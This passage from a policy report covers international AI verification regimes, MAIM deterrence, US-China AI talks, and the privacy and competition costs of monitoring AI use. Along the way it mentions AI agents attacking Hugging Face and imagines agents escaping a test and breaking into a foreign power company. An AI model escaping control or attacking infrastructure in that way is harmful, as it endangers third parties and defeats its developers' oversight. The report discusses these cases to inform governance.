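| Declaration | States declare uranium and plutonium | States would declare chips, which ordinary businesses use by the million |
| Inspection | Samples can reveal past activity years later | A deleted training run may leave no trace on a chip |
| Time to respond | Producing bomb material usually takes months or years | Someone can copy a finished model in hours |
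| Referral | The Security Council can punish most states | The two leading AI powers can both veto sanctions |

The treaty also requires most of its members to forgo something they don't have. An AI agreement would have to restrict the countries that are ahead in AI, so it would more closely resemble the arms-control treaties between Washington and Moscow.

### A club with access to chips

Some proposals would use trade to enforce safety rules. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, suggests an international body that certifies countries instead of companies. To be certified, a country would have to regulate its own developers to an agreed standard. Members would refuse to import goods made using AI from uncertified countries and would stop selling those countries AI hardware. Each government would still inspect and fine its own companies, and the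 international body would only judge whether governments were doing so.

*Chips for Peace* (2024), by Cullen O'Keefe, proposes a club of countries that would regulate their frontier AI developers, share the benefits of AI with each other and jointly keep chips from countries outside the club. The shared benefits would give countries something to gain by complying, which current export controls do not. The main difficulty is that China may be able to make enough of its own chips to do without the club. A member that sells most of the chips would also be reluctant to give up its largest customers.

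*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposes a narrower non-proliferation plan, aimed mainly at keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track weapons-grade uranium, help companies protect model weights from theft, and require safeguards against misuse. Rival powers could agree on this because none benefits if a terrorist group can design a virus.

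### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that considers superhuman AI likely to cause human extinction, published a much stricter proposal. Under the draft by Aaron Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts development of more capable general AI. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the American thresholds discussed earlier, and monitor those above 10²². It would also ban research that makes powerful AI easier to build.

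Owners of clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep them in declared facilities. On the earlier assumptions, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the ban's threshold, so someone who hid a cluster just below the 16-chip limit would gain little. But a hidden cluster of 160 could reach the threshold in six months and would be far too small to find by satellite.

Under the draft, a member that suspects another of a violation can ask it for an explanation. A technical body can also examine the evidence, including tips from national intelligence services, and inspect at short notice. If this does not resolve the matter, members may take what the draft calls protective actions, ranging from economic sanctions to cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, the military destruction of AI hardware. Members could also take these actions against countries that never joined.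 A country that wants to withdraw would first have to help inspectors confirm that it can't build the forbidden systems afterwards.

Under the draft agreement, members could act without the Security Council's approval, which avoids the dependence on the Council that failed in North Korea. But a dispute over a data centre could then lead to war between nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and that technical progress could make one less effective. The draft is most useful for showing how much enforcement a worldwide halt would need.

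### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. They expect that if a state came close to building an AI far more capable than people, it could dominate all other states, or lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and because each state knows this, none would try to build such an AI. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because both would be destroyed. They argue that MAIM already describes the situation between the major powers.

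The threats escalate in steps. A state would first spy on a rival's project, then covertly sabotage it, for example by corrupting a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack data centres or their power supply with cyber weapons, and eventually with missiles. To keep deterrence stable, Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend that governments make these steps known in advance, build large data centres away from cities and let each other see some of what happens inside.

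MAIM works only under demanding conditions. A rival must notice the project in time, recognise that it has crossed a line, and be able to stop it, and the project's owner must believe that the rival will act. As a rough calculation, suppose that a project costs $100 billion and that success is worth $10 trillion to the state building it. If sabotage stops nine projects in ten, a project still has an expected value of $1 trillion, ten times its cost. Unless sabotage also brings other losses, it must succeed at least 99% of the time to deter the state. But a rival can try more than once, and three independent sabotage attempts, each with an 80% chance of success, would stop the project with a probability of 99.2%.

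Critics doubt that a rival would notice in time. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that the size of a data centre is a poor guide to progress, because better algorithms can produce a sudden advance without any visible construction. A state could miss the decisive project or attack a harmless one. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence doesn't require perfect information, and that frontier projects employ many people, use huge facilities and give spies several ways to gain access. This is plausible at present, but the strategy paper also recommends that companies protect their models much better, which would make their progress harder for rivals to observe.

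Escalation is a more serious problem. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, three analysts at the American research institute RAND, warned in 2025 that such a regime could encourage preventive attacks instead of stability. A missile strike on a data centre in China or the United States would be an act of war against a nuclear power, so a rival might not believe the threat, or might believe it and prepare to strike first. Defenders of MAIM answer that the covert steps come first and would often be enough, and that an unrestrained race would be more dangerous. But a company may blame a failed training run on a software fault, in which case covert sabotage could delay the project without deterring anyone.

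It is also unclear what would trigger an attack. Nuclear deterrence threatens a response to an unmistakable event, while AI improves in small steps. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of MIRI argues that deterrence needs clearer lines, drawn well before the danger point. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose watching for the moment when AI systems do AI research largely on their own, and letting governments settle the details in talks. But developers automate research gradually, and two governments could honestly disagree about whether a project had passed that point. A shared definition and some right of inspection would help, but MAIM would then need much of the cooperation it was meant to do without.

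### Where the talks between Washington and Beijing stand

The talks between the United States and China had produced nothing this ambitious by early December 2026. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up the channel at their September summit in Washington. They also agreed on a regular dialogue that was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides would alert each other directly to serious incidents and expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

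The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American chip rule took effect. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said the countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Neither account mentions a way to verify compliance or a penalty for violations. At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports.

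The alert channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Hugging Face could not tell for days whose agents had attacked it. If agents escaped from an American test and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake the attack for sabotage, and a prompt warning from Washington could keep it from striking back. But the developer would first have to notice the escape and tell the government, and American federal law does not yet generally require developers to report escapes. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

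## What does monitoring cost in privacy and competition, and can the cost be cut?

Monitoring reduces users' privacy when a company or government reads their chats, and it can expose developers' trade secrets when an inspector examines their models. Compliance also takes staff and money, which a small firm may find harder to spare than a large one.

### What police can learn from a chat log

Users may tell a chatbot much more than the few words they type into a search engine, including their symptoms, an account of a quarrel at home or a draft letter to a lawyer. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) notes that a chatbot becomes more useful as it remembers more, but its records also become more useful to the police. Monitoring for misuse exposes users further because company staff read flagged chats, and most of those chats can come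 from harmless people, as the earlier example showed.

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits when companies may hand over such records. Pfefferkorn argues that police need a warrant for prompts and replies, because courts have long treated what people type into search engines and web forms as the contents of a communication. To get a warrant, police must persuade a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime. A subpoena, which is easier to get, can be enough for account details such as a name.

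The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, long gave little protection to data held by companies. Under the third-party doctrine, which dates from the 1970s, people who gave information to a bank or phone company could not expect it to stay private from the government. The Supreme Court narrowed that doctrine in *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026. Police investigating a robbery had obtained a warrant ordering Google to supply location data for phones within 150 metres of a credit union. The Court held that acquiring the data was a search, even though it covered only a short period, because location history is very revealing and users don't share it with Google in the ordinary sense. It likened the data to emails and documents on Google's servers, which users reasonably regard as their own.

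*Chatrie* did not concern chatbots, but two questions that Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) draw from it in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* can be asked about chats: how sensitive the data are, and whether the person shared them so that the company itself could use them. Chats are clearly sensitive. On the second question, a government lawyer could argue that a prompt, unlike a location record, is a message to the company's system, which has to process it to reply. A user could answer that wanting a reply from a machine doesn't mean wanting the company to know what the prompt said.

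National Law Review's *Chatrie + the Shrinking Third-Party Doctrine* (2026) is more cautious because the Court did not overrule the doctrine. It also describes an approach Justice Gorsuch favours, under which a company's contracts would help decide whether data stay protected. If courts adopted this approach, terms of service that let staff read chats to detect misuse might weaken users' protection against the government.

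A law that forced AI companies to search chats for crimes might also conflict with the Fourth Amendment. The amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so a company can scan its own service without a warrant. But if a law ordered the scan, a court might treat the company as an agent of the police. The federal law on child sexual abuse material avoids this problem by requiring companies to report what they find but not to look for it.

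### Searching for a prompt instead of a person

In October 2025 a court unsealed the first known federal warrant for ChatGPT data. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) recounts that the administrator of several child abuse websites told an undercover agent about some of his exchanges with ChatGPT. Investigators used the warrant to ask OpenAI whose account was behind those exchanges, and OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet of data.

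Pfefferkorn considers this warrant properly limited, because it was very unlikely to match anyone else. But if OpenAI can find one account from the text of a chat, it can probably also list everyone who asked a particular question. If the question were about poison, a warrant for that list would cover crime novelists and worried parents as well as poisoners. *Chatrie* does not rule out such warrants, because the Court left lower courts to decide when they are reasonable.

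Government demand for user data can grow quickly once a company starts to comply. After Google began complying with warrants for location data on everyone near a crime scene, these warrants came to make up more than a quarter of all the US warrants it received. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply. AI companies could also store less data, but that would make it harder to investigate an attacker who works over several months.

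### European limits and the number of requests

EU data-protection law treats a chat linked to a user as personal data. A company needs a legal basis for processing it, may use it only for stated purposes and may not keep it longer than those purposes require. Stricter rules apply to information about health, religion, politics and sexuality. Preventing misuse can be a valid purpose, but the company must weigh it against users' rights. The EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly rejected laws that made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's communications in case the police needed them later.

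Authorities can now obtain data across borders faster. Since August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has let authorities in one member state order certain online services in another to produce data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. Whether a chatbot is covered may depend on whether storing users' data is a defining part of the service.

According to published figures, governments rarely request AI users' data, but they are doing so more often. The table combines OpenAI's reports for late 2024 and late 2025, its latest totals, and Anthropic's figures for early 2025 and the months that followed.

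| Company and period | Requests for account details and other non-content data | Requests for content such as chats | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

The number of requests for data that OpenAI received rose elevenfold in 18 months, from 71 to 794, which is still only about one per million weekly users. In the second half of 2025, it disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests but only one of the ten emergency requests. OpenAI (2025) requires anyone making an emergency request to explain why there is no time for the normal legal process. Anthropic says it may reject requests that are too broad or vague.

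Private lawsuits can expose far more chats than the police do. In 2025, a court hearing a copyright case brought by the New York Times and others ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would normally have deleted within 30 days. OpenAI called the demand an overreach and appealed. Its duty to keep new chats ended that September, but in January 2026 a judge upheld an order requiring it to give the plaintiffs 20 million chats with identifying details removed. Records that a company keeps to catch criminals can therefore end up with its opponents in an unrelated lawsuit.

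### Bostrom's case for near-total surveillance

Some people would accept a much greater loss of privacy to prevent a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

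He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

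The case for surveillance starts with a hypothetical technology that lets one person destroy a city with materials available everywhere. Governments can't withdraw the materials, and secrecy fails because others will rediscover the method. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. Penalties wouldn't deter them even if they were certain to be caught, so the state would have to stop them while they were still preparing, which would require watching everyone.

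Bostrom illustrates this with a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings, and officers review anything suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says he leaves the drawbacks almost entirely aside, so the paper is not a complete case for building such a system.

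The economist Robin Hanson objects, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* on Overcoming Bias, that he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage over time. He also warns that extreme cases are a poor basis for policy. Data on past attacks can't rule out a sudden discovery, but Hanson's point counts against building a monitoring system before anyone has identified a specific danger.

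Another objection is that the system could itself cause a catastrophe. A tyrannical government could use the panopticon to intercept every opposition meeting as well as every plot, and so might never fall. Bostrom includes human and automated checks on the officers, but the same government would control those checks.

Monitoring could lead to harmless people being imprisoned and still miss some attackers. Bostrom mentions that a frightened state might lock people up once unreliable indicators put the chance of their attempting a city-destroying act above 1%. At exactly 1%, it would imprison 99 harmless people for every real attacker. And if the panopticon stopped 99.9% of 8,000 attackers, eight would still get through, each able to destroy a city.

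Narrower measures are more promising when a dangerous act depends on something scarce. For biological weapons, Bostrom suggests background checks in some laboratories and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers. This would help even if an open-weight model explained how to make a virus, because the user would still have to order the DNA. These measures also don't require monitoring most people's conversations. Bostrom is right that they would fail against a weapon made entirely from common ingredients, but nobody has shown that AI has created one.

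### How developers could lose their secrets

A developer's most valuable secrets are its model weights, code and training data. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could expose this information, hinder innovation and concentrate power in the hands of whoever does the checking. Keeping a copy of the weights on a regulator's computer also creates a safety risk, because spies could steal that copy too. The AI Act obliges authorities to keep what they learn confidential, but this legal duty doesn't protect the information from hackers.

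The techniques below let someone check a fact while seeing less of the underlying data. Some protect users and others protect developers.

### Patterns without individual chats

Anthropic's Clio, described in a 2024 paper by Alex Tamkin and colleagues, shows analysts patterns in conversations without showing them the conversations themselves. Claude first reads each conversation and notes features such as its topic, with instructions to omit personal details. Software then groups conversations with similar notes, and Claude writes a title and summary for each group. Finally, the system discards groups with too few users and checks the remaining summaries for private information. An analyst might see that 0.4% of chats concern tax forms, but not which users wrote those chats or what those users earn.

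In a test on about 20,000 artificial chats, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Analysing 100,000 chats cost only about $49. The method reveals common patterns but little about a lone attacker, whose chats would form a group too small to appear.

Clio's privacy protection depends on Claude leaving out the right details, which nobody can guarantee mathematically. In 2025, researchers at Google proposed a related system, Urania, that strictly limits how much one user's chats can affect the results, though its results are less detailed. Anthropic also keeps the original conversations. When Clio helped it find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, staff had to trace the pattern back to the accounts to ban them.

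### Computers that hide data from their owners

Confidential computing keeps data encrypted in a computer's memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The processor starts a program in a protected area and signs a certificate that identifies it. Anyone who wants to use the program checks the certificate before sending the key to their data. The program then releases only the results that everyone has agreed on. For example, an AI company could run its misuse detector this way and let staff see only flagged chats.

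The certificate proves which program ran, but not that the program is free of errors. Outsiders can still observe when the computer was busy and how much data it handled. The method is fast enough for everyday use. In 2025, Marcin Chrapek and colleagues found that it reduced the throughput of language models on Nvidia's H100 chips by 4% to 8%.

Security is a bigger problem than speed. In October 2025, researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to read data passing between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems and showed that an attacker could fake the certificates. The attack requires physical access to the server, so confidential computing may protect a user from a curious employee, but a regulator can't rely on it alone against a developer that owns the data centre.

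### Proving a fact without revealing why it is true

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Anna has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to Ben, who is colour-blind. She wants to prove that they differ in colour without telling him which is which. Ben puts both balls behind his back, decides at random whether to swap them, and shows them again. Anna says whether he swapped them, and they repeat this 20 times. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right every time would be about one in a million. Her correct answers therefore convince Ben that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

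A developer could use the same principle to prove that a secret model passed a test. It would publish a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, run the test and produce a mathematical proof that a model with that fingerprint achieved the required score. The regulator would learn the fingerprint and the result but not the weights. To check that customers were using the same model, the regulator would also need proof that it generated a sample of the answers they received.

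These proofs take a lot of computation. The 2024 system zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. In 2025, zkGPT took less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Without a proof, GPT-2 can do the same calculation in a fraction of a second. Frontier models are much larger, and proving a whole training run would take far more work than proving one answer.

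### Inspectors who receive only a yes or no

Nuclear inspectors have developed devices that measure a warhead and display only whether it matches its declaration. An AI inspection could work similarly. The developer and the inspector would first examine a computer that neither of them controls alone. The developer would load its model, and the inspector would load test questions that the developer had not seen. The computer would run the test, show "pass" or "fail" and erase everything else. This would keep the developer's weights secret and let the inspector reuse the questions.

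A single answer reveals little, but an inspector can combine several to work out a score. Asking whether it is above 50%, then above 75%, and so on narrows it to within 0.1 percentage points in ten questions. The two sides should therefore fix the questions and pass marks in advance. They also need a procedure for failed tests, because a developer cannot tell from a bare "fail" what to repair, and a court would have little evidence for a penalty.

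Much of the technology for such checks is not ready, so a regulator that wants to protect secrets now would have to combine commercially available confidential computing with older methods, such as letting inspectors work on the developer's premises and forbidding them to take copies away.

### Do compliance costs protect large firms?

The cost of complying with a safety rule depends only partly on a company's size. Suppose compliance takes 20 people who each cost $300,000 a year, or $6 million in total. That is 0.012% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, but 60% for a start-up with $10 million. A rule that applied equally to both would shield the larger company from competition.

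Experience in other fields gives this worry some support. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites estimates of $55 billion for initial compliance with California's consumer privacy law and $61 billion for work against financial crime in the United States and Canada. It also cites research finding that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation caused about a third of the apps in Google's store to disappear. The study of websites discussed earlier found that the market for outside technology companies became 17% more concentrated in the week after the regulation took effect, because websites were more likely to drop the smaller companies.

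Exemptions can change this pattern. In a working paper, Francesco Trebbi and colleagues estimate that the average American firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks. The share is highest at workplaces with around 500 employees and lower at smaller and larger ones. This fits a system that exempts the smallest firms and lets the largest spread their costs.

In the example, a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold in California's SB 53 would spend 1.2% of its revenue on compliance, which is noticeable but unlikely to keep it out of the market. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ training operations, regardless of revenue. O'Keefe and Frazier estimate that a training run of 10²⁶ operations cost roughly $100 million in 2023, so one of 10²⁵ would have cost about $10 million, and prices have fallen since. A well-funded start-up could therefore face the EU's duties long before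 California's.

The claim that regulation protects large firms is therefore strong for broad laws but weak for rules that cover only a few rich developers. Such narrow rules can still affect smaller firms indirectly, for example if their cloud provider asks them for more documents. Legislators also have to choose between a lighter burden and wider coverage, since exemptions can leave out small firms with dangerous models.

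### Will AI make compliance cheap?

O'Keefe and Frazier, who place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation, argue that AI will ease this choice. They expect AI agents to take over much of the work that safety laws require, such as searching models for weaknesses, running tests, watching for incidents and drafting reports. The cost of reaching a given level of safety would then fall as AI improved.

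They propose that some laws take effect only once compliance can be automated cheaply enough. In one example, a law would restrict the export of model weights that make it much easier for a non-expert to engineer a pathogen. It would take effect one month after the commerce secretary found that a tool could identify such models with error rates of at most 1%, for no more than $10,000 per test. Even a small developer could afford that, and software companies would have a reason to build the tool.

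O'Keefe and Frazier concede that the danger could arrive before the tool does. A model that helps people make pathogens would then remain legal to export because testing for that ability was still expensive. For catastrophic risks, applying the rule to the largest developers immediately and using the cost trigger only for smaller ones would be safer. A malicious developer could also use the tool's scores to train a model to be good at designing pathogens, so access to the tool would need controls.

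AI won't reduce some of the burdens of compliance. It can't guard a building or shorten a six-month waiting period that a law requires before a release, and companies still have to pay people where a rule calls for human judgement. The argument that AI will make compliance cheaper is also a forecast, and much of the evidence for it comes from companies that sell compliance software. Cheaper paperwork would help small firms, but it wouldn't make a developer report something it wants to hide.

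### Keeping monitoring powers from being abused

A government could use the same powers against its critics. Pfefferkorn (2025) asks whether OpenAI would contest a warrant aimed at prompts about protests, abortion or immigration status, and whether its chief executive's ties to the Trump administration would influence that decision. The Global Network Initiative's *“Hard” Governance in AI Deployment* says that police in the United States and the United Kingdom have already demanded chatbot logs and that other countries will probably follow.

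Companies face a similar risk, because a regulator with access to every developer's internal records could look hardest for faults in those whose politics the government dislikes. The federal order to stop using Anthropic's products shows that a government may be willing to punish a developer over a disagreement, even without such records.

American law offers several checks on the government. A judge has to approve a warrant, and the First Amendment forbids the government from retaliating against a person or company for its speech. Users can challenge a demand for their data if they know about it, and OpenAI and Anthropic generally promise to tell them. But a court can forbid the company from telling them, and investigators may look for a judge who approves warrants easily. A lawsuit over retaliation can take months, and the company may lose customers in the meantime.

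A monitoring law could bar an AI regulator from passing users' data to the police or immigration authorities without a warrant, and require it to delete data it no longer needs. Baker and colleagues recommend limiting verification to work that uses thousands of advanced chips, which would exempt ordinary users and small firms. They also suggest requiring several parties to approve the use of any monitoring device that could shut chips down.

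Choosing some inspections at random would make it harder to single out a disfavoured company. But random inspections probably did much less to cut pollution in Gujarat than the ones officials chose. A regulator could make it harder to single out a company while still letting officials choose some inspections, by inspecting every frontier developer on a common schedule and giving written reasons, which a court could review, for any extra visit.

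All these checks rely on courts that are willing to rule against the government. In a country without such courts, a user's chats are safe from the authorities only if the company never stored them or can't read them.
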